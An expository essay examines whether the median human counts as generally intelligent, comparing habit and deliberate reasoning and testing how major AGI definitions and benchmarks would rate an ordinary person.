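# Is the Median Human Generally Intelligent? Ordinary Behaviour, Deliberate Reasoning and the Human Benchmark for AGI

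## The question and the distinctions it depends on

General intelligence is the ability to work out how to handle a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example, so they have become the usual measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence at some stated level. Writers on AI disagree about the level, and several set it at or near that of the ordinary person. Psychologists who study reasoning often describe ordinary people as reluctant reasoners who rely on quick, automatic responses when those are good enough. If both are right, the benchmark for AGI is someone who gets through much of the day without reasoning. This report asks whether that person is generally intelligent in the sense the AGI definitions use.

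A dispatcher at a small delivery firm drives to work by her usual route and could not say afterwards whether the second set of lights was red. Over coffee she tells a colleague that the new bus lanes will put the high street's shops out of business, which she heard from a caller on the radio and has not thought about since. At eleven a van breaks down with a school's lunches on board, and the firm has no procedure for that. She looks up which drivers are nearby and finds one whose van has a cold compartment but no room. She rings a customer to ask whether the sofa in that van can wait until four, then has the driver leave it at the depot so that the food will fit.

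A sceptic about human intelligence would point to the drive and the bus lanes, and add that most of her day looks like that. A defender would point to the twenty minutes she spent on the van. Both describe her accurately, but they disagree about whether "intelligent" refers to what she can do or to what she usually does.

### General intelligence and the median human

One way to define general intelligence is to compare species. *General intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, starts from the fact that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while humans learn to build both, along with many other things evolution never prepared them for. Human brains seem to have something that makes this possible and that chimpanzee brains lack. The ability is very wide but uneven. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus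 is in an objective sense the easier task.

Generality in this sense comes in degrees. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes judging it by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. The page describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but only Beth can easily find her way somewhere new. The dispatcher is like Alice at eight in the morning and like Beth at eleven, so we should be careful about classifying whole people as one or the other. The page also concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

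General intelligence in this sense is different from IQ. Psychologists infer a common factor, *g*, from the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests, and *g* describes how people differ from one another. LessWrong's entry is about the ability that separates people from chimpanzees, and someone with an average or low IQ could have plenty of it.

Writers cite feats such as special relativity, skyscrapers and moon rockets as proof of human generality. Einstein, a very unusual man, worked out special relativity, and skyscrapers took large organisations and generations of accumulated engineering. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows what some human brains can do with a culture behind them, but not how much of that ability the median human shares.

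The median human is the person at the middle of the adult population on a stated ability, with half of adults above and half below. The ability has to be stated because the person in the middle for arithmetic is rarely in the middle for map-reading, and no one is median at everything. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a "human level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ by culture, upbringing, schooling and the tools they can reach. This objection seems correct for a human level in general, but it has less force against a median on one named ability in one named population, which is an ordinary statistic. Differences in tools are a problem even there, because the dispatcher probably couldn't get lunch to the school without her phone and her screen of van positions.

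A more radical objection is that humans are not general at all. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people only feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their favourite example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so they argue that he is bad at chess by any standard other than the human one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered a version of this argument from Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, roughly the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Goldfeder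 and colleagues reply that humans fall short of both, because with finite memory, time and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is surely true, but the definition used here requires only a wide range of abilities, and the same paper grants that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

### Habit and deliberate reasoning

A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision, like the dispatcher's turn at the second set of lights. Deliberate reasoning is slow, effortful thinking that represents a problem and compares options before acting. The best-known account of how the two fit together is dual-process theory, and *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) gives a standard statement of it. Type 1 processing, also known as System 1 or fast thinking, starts automatically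 when the right stimulus appears and makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processing, or slow thinking, needs working memory and lets a person keep an imagined situation apart from the real one. The dispatcher can picture the sofa at the depot while knowing that it is still on the van. On a common version of the theory, Type 1 supplies a default response, which Type 2 then leaves alone or overrides. Because Type 2 takes effort, people often avoid it, which is why psychologists call them "cognitive misers". But as *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* points out, the two kinds of processing often reach the same answer, and in those cases relying on Type 1 is efficient.

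Popular versions of the theory add many other traits to each type of thinking, such as fast, unconscious and associative for one, and slow, conscious and rule-based for the other. These traits often go together, but they need not. *Dual Process Theory*, a paper on how the theory fits with newer accounts of the mind, notes that six such pairs allow 64 combinations, so it would be surprising if only two occurred. Fast thinking can also follow rules. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes how practice makes a rule implicit, until a clinician recognises a patient's pattern without working through it. A dispatcher with thirty years' experience might have solved the van problem in ten seconds in much the same way. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges the related assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers the other cannot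 reach.

So we cannot measure a person's intelligence by counting the minutes she spends in slow thought. Ten seconds of trained recognition may draw on more past reasoning than an hour of fretting. The opinion about the bus lanes also came quickly, but she had not reasoned her way to it, then or earlier.

### Capacity, use and exceptional achievement

People who argue about whether ordinary humans are intelligent tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether the median person has the capacity to reason through an unfamiliar problem when trying, given time and suitable instruction. The second is how often, and on what, they use that capacity unprompted. The third is whether they match the exceptional achievements of the most able people.

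For the dispatcher, the answers to these questions differ. She has the capacity, at least for problems of this kind, though a puzzle further from her trade would be a harder test. She uses it inconsistently, since she applied it to the van but not to the bus lanes. She has achieved nothing exceptional, such as inventing a new method of routing, and if she had, she would not be a good example of the median human. Someone who says flatly that she is or is not generally intelligent is answering only one of these questions, often without noticing.

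The distinction between capacity and use has a basis in psychology. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* summarises the view of the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who separates the capacity for deliberate reasoning from the ability to know when and how to apply it. Two people with equal capacity can therefore differ greatly in how sensibly they behave, because one is more disposed to stop and think.

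It also affects what evidence can show. Solving a new problem shows that a person had the capacity to solve it, but failing to reason when nobody has asked her to shows very little about whether she could. *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* (Feiman, 2023) makes a similar but narrower point about laboratory tasks that set one mental process against another. It argues that watching one process interfere with another reveals little about how the second works on its own.

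A defender of the median human can abuse the appeal to capacity. A capacity that never appears under any conditions is hard to tell from no capacity, and "with suitable instruction" can cover a lot of help. If a teacher has to walk someone through every step, the reasoning is mostly the teacher's. So anyone who claims that a person has a capacity should say how much help she had and whether she could then solve a new problem without it.

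The dispatcher reroutes vans for a living, but in six years she has never checked whether her own drive to work is the quickest one. This is an example of unapplied intelligence, meaning reasoning ability that a person shows on set problems but does not apply to her own goals and choices. People disagree about whether it should count against her. It doesn't if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, but it looks more like a deficiency if intelligence is the ability to get what one wants. Even then, her habit is sensible if the few minutes she might save are not worth the effort of finding out.

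Exceptional achievement confuses the question in a different way, because both sides of the dispute about human generality argue from the most capable people. When Hassabis defended human brains against LeCun, he cited the invention of chess, science and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Carlsen, the best chess player alive, and add that most people cannot compose like Beethoven. These examples are not evidence about the median human, who did not invent chess and would lose to Carlsen about as badly as Carlsen loses to a computer.

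### What the yardstick decides

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test to offer. Some of the evidence was a direct comparison with people. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that drops its subject into unfamiliar environments with no instructions in words, and the subject has to discover the goal as well as reach it. Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. (A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a test also given to machines, so "median" here means the middle of the people who took the test.)

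This is strong evidence if the bar for general intelligence is an ordinary person's capacity to cope with the unfamiliar, but not if the bar is the best human work in every field. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, also warns against taking a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

The choice of human benchmark can change the date of AGI's arrival by years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's scale. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence is the level above both, where a machine is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

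The choice of human benchmark also shapes what people expect AGI to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* reported that the remark annoyed people. An employer who hires a median human gets her capacity, and supplies the deadlines and manager that make her use it. A machine equal to her in capacity could sort out the broken-down van when told to, but one that copied how she uses that capacity would, if left to itself, mostly repeat what had worked before and what it had heard. Neither machine is what many people now picture. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who finds that many people say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Musser suggests treating generality and level of ability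 separately, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good.

Machines are mostly tested on set problems, with a prompt and a reason to finish, so their scores measure capacity. Comparing those scores with people's everyday behaviour would favour the machine, and it would be equally unfair to compare a chatbot's careless mistakes with a person's best work.

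### How the dispute arose

The term AGI is older than the debate about the median human. According to *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists in 2001. The debate owes much to an online discussion of why people pursue their goals so badly. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon (2010) argued that people mostly act from habit and impulse, and that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence". Writers were still extending this argument in May 2026. A second strand of the debate dates from 2019, when OpenAI's language model GPT-2 produced text that looked normal when skimmed but was incoherent when read closely. Some readers concluded that much human talk may require only a sense of which words go together.

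From 2023 on, the argument moved to the definition of AGI. That year, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in an essay that AGI had already arrived, and Altman made his remark about the median human. Legg described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". Marcus objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this moved the goalposts from a standard the two men had discussed publicly the year before. *A Definition of AGI* instead uses a "well-educated adult", which is a higher bar than the median adult in any country where most adults have only modest schooling.

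## What definitions of AGI require of an ordinary person

The main definitions of AGI were written with machines in mind, but each also implies a standard for people. The early ones are easy to meet. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes Ben Goertzel's 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The dispatcher who rerouted the school lunches can do all of that. Goertzel's wording doesn't mention human performance, and he still thinks the human level is "an arbitrary point", as he told Musser. Later definitions are more exact, and an ordinary person does much worse on some of them.

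### A measure with no pass mark

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that could rank a person, a dog and a chatbot on one scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's general "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and a player who guesses the number of heads wins the coins. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. They allow only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, and $E$ is the set of all such environments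 that a computer could simulate.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes three more bits to describe counts for an eighth as much. The sum of the weighted rewards is $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights build Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into the definition. Legg and Hutter defend this with a familiar kind of test question, in which an intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. With different weights,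 a person and a program might change places in the ranking.

Nobody can calculate the dispatcher's score, because there is no general way to compute $K$, and the scale has no pass mark. Legg and Hutter expected a human to do well in extremely simple environments. They were unsure how a human would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people.

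Their ranking of simple programs is more relevant to people who live by habit. One program keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, and usually repeats whichever action has been best rewarded. It ranks above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which can only play chess. A program with a longer memory that also plans one step further ahead ranks higher still. It will climb a playground slide for no immediate reward, because it predicts that the ride down will bring more reward than sitting at the bottom. So habit counts as intelligence on this scale as far as it earns reward, but unused ability doesn't count. If the dispatcher could find a quicker way to work but never looks for one, she scores the same on that problem as someone who couldn't find it.

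### Definitions based on typical people

Legg's minimal AGI is a much easier standard to apply. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast he defined the standard as "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", and he used nearly the same wording on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A median adult may not meet this standard, even though the wording seems to guarantee it, because the phrase covers a long list of things and someone who can do nearly all of them may not be able to do every one. If 95% of adults could do any given one of fifty unrelated tasks, only about 8% could do all fifty.

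Legg's proposed test is stricter than the definition. According to The Decoder, the system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access to it must spend months looking for a weak point without finding one. The dispatcher's colleagues would find a weak point in her fairly quickly, perhaps that she cannot follow the rules of a card game or that she gets lost in large buildings.

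Google DeepMind's most recent wording is more ambitious. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay of the company's new institute reserves the term AGI for a system with every cognitive capability that a human brain has. Legg, the institute's managing editor, said at the time that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. If "capabilities" means broad ones such as memory and reasoning, the dispatcher has them all. If it means everything that any brain has ever managed, neither she nor Einstein meets the standard.

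An ordinary adult obviously counts as the median human in Sam Altman's remark, but whether an employer would want her as a coworker depends on the job. Miessler objected in a newsletter that a median IQ is 100, and guessed that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs closer to 120. He also thought the important part of Altman's idea was that an employer can hire such a person to learn almost anything. By that standard, an ordinary adult does rather well.

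### Definitions based on skilled or educated people

*Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, grades systems by percentile. A "Competent" AGI performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one (formerly "Virtuoso") reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

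For each task, "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in five can write computer code, the median coder is better at it than 90% of all adults. The median adult is a beginner at most skilled work outside her own job, so she would probably be rated "Emerging", the level for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The paper gave ChatGPT the same rating in 2023.

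That result is odd because the authors assume that individual people are generally intelligent. They say so when explaining why a system probably wouldn't have to pass every task, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also treat the ability to learn new skills, and to know when to ask for help, as essential to generality. An ordinary adult would do much better on those than on a list of skills she has never had a reason to acquire.

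OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". No individual has ever met this standard, since even a brilliant surgeon would do worse than ordinary plumbers, translators and bookkeepers at their own jobs. *Position* places OpenAI's threshold at its "Exceptional" level, and the definition makes more sense as a description of something that could replace a workforce than as a test of one mind. It also requires autonomy, which would count against a person who works well only under supervision.

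*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and as proficient in its thinking as a "well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten components, using a map of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. These include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. Each component is worth 10%, and a system needs the full 100% to count as AGI. The standard is meant to cover abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them.

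Even so, the list is demanding. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and the mathematics goes up to calculus. Many graduates would get something wrong, and most adults are not graduates, even in the United States. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reports census figures showing that 37% of Americans aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022. The median American in that group had some college education but no degree of any kind.

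Requiring 100% also excludes clearly intelligent people. A deaf professor, for example, would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, which covers speech recognition, rhythm and musical judgment. If the threshold is below 100%, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the scoring for this, because a high average can hide the complete absence of an ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors do not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. For a person, the question is whether having an ability is sufficient or whether they must also use it without being prompted.

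### Why few people are average at everything

Many of these definitions require a certain level on many abilities at once, which is harder than reaching that level on any one of them. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. In their view, a system that scores below the sample's median on even one faculty shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". This raises the question of how many people would score at or above the median on all ten.

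Suppose first that the ten abilities are independent, so that a person's score on one doesn't help predict her scores on the others. Scoring above the median on all ten is then as likely as tossing ten heads in a row, so 1 person in 1,024 would do it.

Real abilities are correlated, as the evidence for *g* shows, and two of the ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are defined as combinations of the other eight. Suppose instead that scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. Then 1 person in 11 passes. For $n$ abilities, the proportion who pass is $1/(n+1)$.

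Write a person's score on ability $i$ as

$$X_i = \frac{G + S_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $G$ is a part common to all her abilities and $S_i$ is specific to ability $i$. All these parts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of each score comes from $G$, which gives every pair of scores a correlation of 0.5. The median score is 0, so she is above the median on ability $i$ exactly when $S_i$ is greater than $-G$. To be above it on all of them, she needs $-G$ to be smaller than every one of the $n$ specific parts. But the bell curve is symmetrical, so $-G$ has the same distribution as each $S_i$. That makes $n+1$ independent draws from one distribution, any of which is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance that it is $-G$ is $1/(n+1)$.

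The same reasoning applies if the rule is less strict. Since $-G$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, a person is as likely to be above the median on none of the ten abilities as on five or on all ten.

| Abilities on which a person must be above the median | Share who pass if abilities are independent | Share who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
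| At least 9 | 1% | 18% |
| At least 8 | 5% | 27% |
| At least 6 | 38% | 45% |

Definitions use different rows. *Position* asks for "most" tasks, but expects that to mean a very high percentage. AGI Society describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage with a pass mark of eight tasks out of ten, though those tasks don't involve medians. Dividing abilities more finely makes the standard harder to meet. With a hundred abilities and the same correlation, only 1 person in 101 would be above the median on all of them.

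So "median at everything" describes few real people. A machine exactly at the median on all ten abilities would match half of humanity on any one of them, which is how Burnell and colleagues describe such a system. Under the second set of assumptions, though, ten people in eleven would be worse than the machine on at least one ability, and the same proportion would be better on at least one. Someone may fail this standard by being only slightly below the median on one ability, which is a poor reason to deny that she is generally intelligent.

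### The argument over excluding most humans

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that a machine able to do "anything a human can do" would need more than ordinary human ability, because different people can do very different things. It would have to match Einstein in physics and everyone else at what they do best.

Some of the tests that *Position* reviews support this. Marcus once proposed five tasks for AGI. A median adult could understand a film, cook in a stranger's kitchen and probably follow a novel, but could not write a bug-free 10,000-line program or translate mathematical proofs into symbols. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which very few people of any ability could do.

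The post proposes reserving "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer. "Weak AGI" would need only human-level reasoning, and "baby AGI" would solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average. The post argues that if the bar is set at genius level, people will not notice how fast AI is improving, and that "superintelligence" already names systems that match or beat the best humans.

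One reader replied that a definition sucks if it *includes* most humans. The reader argued that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most humans lack. People who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will, in this reader's view, expect "AGI" to mean a machine with those abilities. The author answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which is also the title of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject.

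The rejoinder is fair about what readers expect, but it is much weaker as evidence about people's abilities. If great discoveries need rare abilities, most people won't make them, but they may still be able to work out an unfamiliar problem.

Another reader noted that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet an AGI that couldn't play a passable game would seem deficient. As a compromise, the reader proposed that AGI should match, on every computer task, a median human who has had a month's training. The author more or less agreed, provided that the training suited the task and the machine could have it too.

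This is fairer, because not knowing the rules of chess is no evidence of how well someone thinks. It shifts the question from what people know to what they can learn. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has the same emphasis, and the participants cite him for the idea that AGI is about not knowing how to do something and then figuring it out. The change also specifies how much help a person may have, which people often leave vague when they appeal to capacity.

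A month is plenty of time to learn chess or a booking system, but most people would still be beginners after a month of studying tax law or radiology. A machine could therefore meet this standard and still be of little use to a hospital. As with the ten abilities, a real person who took every course would finish below the median in many of them.

### Crediting people with intelligence on weak evidence

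General intelligence may not need a threshold. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took this view in a 2026 *Nature* commentary arguing that current AI systems are generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps of their argument. They accept that any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but think some cases are clear, since humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they do and say and by the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. Large language models now provide more evidence of this kind than we ask of any individual, so Chen and his co-authors conclude that, in fairness, we should credit the models with general intelligence too.

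The premise about people is surely right. Someone who chatted with the dispatcher about the weather for ten minutes would not wonder whether she had general intelligence.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on the argument, thinks it is reasonable to infer intelligence from behaviour in people but not in machines. In principle, a large enough look-up table could produce the right output for any typed input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When we judge a stranger, we also know she has a human brain, and we assume she is doing something similar to what we do. He compares this with recognising fruit in a grocery, where a glance is normally enough, but not if people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

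Maudlin's reply explains why ten minutes of small talk can be enough to convince us that someone is generally intelligent. But it also implies that most of our confidence comes from an assumption about human brains in general, and very little from the conversation. Our habit of crediting everyone with general intelligence is therefore not evidence that the median human has it.

Other philosophers objected to the definition. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and his co-authors had replied to this sort of worry by comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave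 answers only when someone consulted it. Their reply implies that a person who reasons well only when asked is as intelligent as one who does so unprompted. Conner's view would instead make how people choose and pursue their own goals part of their general intelligence.

### Whether humans are general at all

Chen and his co-authors also assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran identified this as the important step.

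Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors hold the opposite view. They point to human blind spots and also separate two claims that people often confuse. One is that an average educated person can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both claims circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. They argue that evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world and that we are poor at much else.

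Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if given the right program. They say a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and their point about finite time and memory would apply even if it were true.

The Turing-machine defence is too generous to the median human. Anyone who can follow written instructions could carry out any computation with endless paper and patience, so the dispatcher would be exactly as general as Einstein. Easwaran's comment on Turing suggests that the defence leaves out speed. A universal machine can do whatever any other machine does, but usually much more slowly, and if intelligent behaviour has to suit the circumstances, that slowness may make it much less intelligent. If the dispatcher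 had taken until Thursday to plan the school lunches, the plan would have come too late to be useful. LeCun's standard, by contrast, is too strict. Magnus Carlsen fails it at chess, so it cannot be used to distinguish him from the dispatcher.

The charge of circularity holds against definitions that refer to whatever people typically do, since people could hardly fail to meet them. A definition that requires working out how to handle many kinds of unfamiliar problem isn't circular, because most adults might be bad at that, and we can only find out by observing what they do with such problems.

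## The argument that people mostly run on habit, and the reply that nearly everyone can reason generally

Some writers think that most adults are bad at unfamiliar problems, and that we miss this because fluent talk and practised routine look so much like thinking. Their case comes from essays and the comments under them, not from experiments, and no single writer makes all of it. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

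1. People mostly act from habit, impulse and association, and seldom reason about what they are doing.
2. Much of what they read, say and write needs only a feel for which words go together.
3. If they could reason generally, they would do it more often, because it would pay.
4. Few of them could follow a piece of abstract practical reasoning even if someone laid it out for them.
5. The first species to build a civilisation should be barely clever enough to do it, and that species is ours.
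6. So the median human is at best only just generally intelligent.

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon makes the claims about habit and about how few people could follow the reasoning. One of her readers added the evolutionary claim, and Sarah Constantin and Robin Hanson wrote about words. The argument also needs the assumption that people who could reason generally would do it more often, though nobody says this outright. Without that assumption, the claims about habit and words only describe how people spend their time.

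That people rarely reason is weak evidence that they can't. Someone who speaks Portuguese only once a year can still speak it. Reasoning also takes time. Another of Salamon's readers imagined a lucky charm that let a student guess well enough to pass calculus. The student wouldn't get the best marks, but could finish a year's worth of tests while the rest of the class was still on the first. This reader thought human pattern-matching worked the same way. If so, even a very capable person would rely on habit most of the time. Her failure to reason would count against her only when reasoning took little effort, the gain was large, and she knew this.

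### The 5% guess and the sphere test

Salamon's essay lists some habits that help people reach their goals, such as working out how they could tell whether they had succeeded. She guesses that perhaps 5% of the population has enough abstract reasoning skill to understand why these habits would be useful once somebody points them out. This is a claim about what people can understand, even with help. If it were right, it would nearly settle the matter, because nineteen in twenty adults couldn't see the point of checking whether a plan was working.

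The essay gives no data for the figure. One reader thought at least 95% could understand and agree with the advice, only 5% could compose it if asked, and 0.5% would think of composing it unasked. These are also guesses, but they separate three abilities that are easy to confuse. Another reader pointed out that most of the advice is standard in business books, self-help and sports training. So many people probably wouldn't sell it if only one adult in twenty could see the point of it.

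Salamon also says that understanding the advice is very different from acting on it. She knows that she is safe on the glass floor of a tall building and that ice cream is unhealthy, but knowing this doesn't automatically change what she wants to do. This seems true, and it damages the wider argument. If people who reason well also fail to act strategically, that failure doesn't show that someone lacks the ability to reason.

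When a reader said she was underestimating the average person, Salamon agreed that she might be. She suggested that someone pick strangers at a grocery store and test them, and reported a simpler trial that she and two friends had just run. They asked five native English-speaking American adults what a sphere is, and three answered correctly. They accepted "a ball", "orange-shaped" and "a 3D circle", but not "a circle".

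This shows almost nothing. Even if the five people had been a random sample, three out of five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Some people may say "circle" while picturing a ball, and one reader suggested having them pick a sphere out of a set of objects instead. Others may suspect a trick when an embarrassed stranger asks them an easy question and explains that it has to do with a bet. Salamon also couldn't clearly remember the wrong answers. The biggest problem is that even a perfect version of the test would measure vocabulary. A four-year-old can tell a ball from a plate without knowing the word "sphere", and an adult who knows the word might be very bad at planning.

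Her experience as a tutor is more informative. She taught people who were training to be high school maths teachers, and many of them could memorise the formula for the volume of a sphere without realising that it applied to a ball. But their eyes often lit up when she told them that "sphere" meant ball-shaped, so they lacked a definition rather than the ability to use it. Another tutor needed more than a week of daily sessions to get across that a circle "with center point A" has A in the middle and not on the edge, though this tutor acknowledged that bad teaching might have been to blame.

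### Whether the first civilised species is barely intelligent

The evolutionary argument starts from how recent civilisation is. Suppose our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly over millions of years until the cleverest could begin to transform the world. They would have started at once, and the time since then is far too short for evolution to have made us much more intelligent. We should therefore expect to be "roughly as stupid as it's possible to be" for a species with some members who can start transforming the world.

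This argument works only if intelligence was the last requirement to be met. Humans with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for well over a hundred thousand years, which suggests that something else was missing. One of Salamon's readers proposed that modern science and industry needed a dense enough population and good enough communications, especially paper and printing, in which case people may have had more than enough intelligence all along. On this view, China around 1200 and the Mediterranean around AD 1 came close, and fairly small accidents could have started the industrial revolution in either place.

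The argument is also about the cleverest members of the species. If they were only just able to start a civilisation, the median human presumably could not have done so, which is a worse result than "on the cusp". But a person can be generally intelligent without being able to start a civilisation. And someone who is barely generally intelligent is still generally intelligent, just as someone who passes a driving test by a single mark can drive.

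### Fluent text without reasoning

The claim about words comes mostly from GPT-2. *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) reproduces the model's answer to a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. According to the answer, it is widely agreed that the war was a war of slavery on behalf of capitalism, but this isn't what most people think of. Constantin thought it read like a real C-student's paper. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she went through other samples OpenAI had published. In one, scientists name some unicorns after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence the unicorns have four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk.

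When Constantin skimmed the samples from OpenAI's model, they all looked normal, and she noticed the nonsense only when she read carefully. She paid more attention to subjects that interested her, so a passage of invented Spanish history struck her as obviously absurd, while one about video games, which she finds boring, seemed fine. She concluded that the model could "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot", meaning that people who weren't paying attention would think a person had written its text. She also suspected that much human speech works the same way.

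Her source for that was *Better Babblers*, an earlier essay by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson describes writing as a matter of knowing which words go together. The simplest such knowledge is which word tends to follow the last one or two, and a computer can learn this by counting. He calls these patterns low-order correlations, and he calls talk that relies on them babbling. The dispatcher's opinion about the bus lanes is an example. Experts also understand how the concepts fit together. Hanson calls this deep structure, and simple correlations don't capture it. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought that the median student mostly learned the correlations. He also found babbling in polite conversation, TED talks and punditry.

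It doesn't follow that people who produce such talk are doing what GPT-2 did. A shopkeeper may understand the numbers she multiplies, even though a pocket calculator gets the same answer without understanding them. One of Constantin's readers also suggested a kinder explanation of skimming. We fail to notice a repeated "the" because we correct it automatically, and we may do the same with a contradiction, reading a muddled passage in the way that makes the most sense. A reader who does this misses the mistake, but she uses a good deal of knowledge about the world to correct it.

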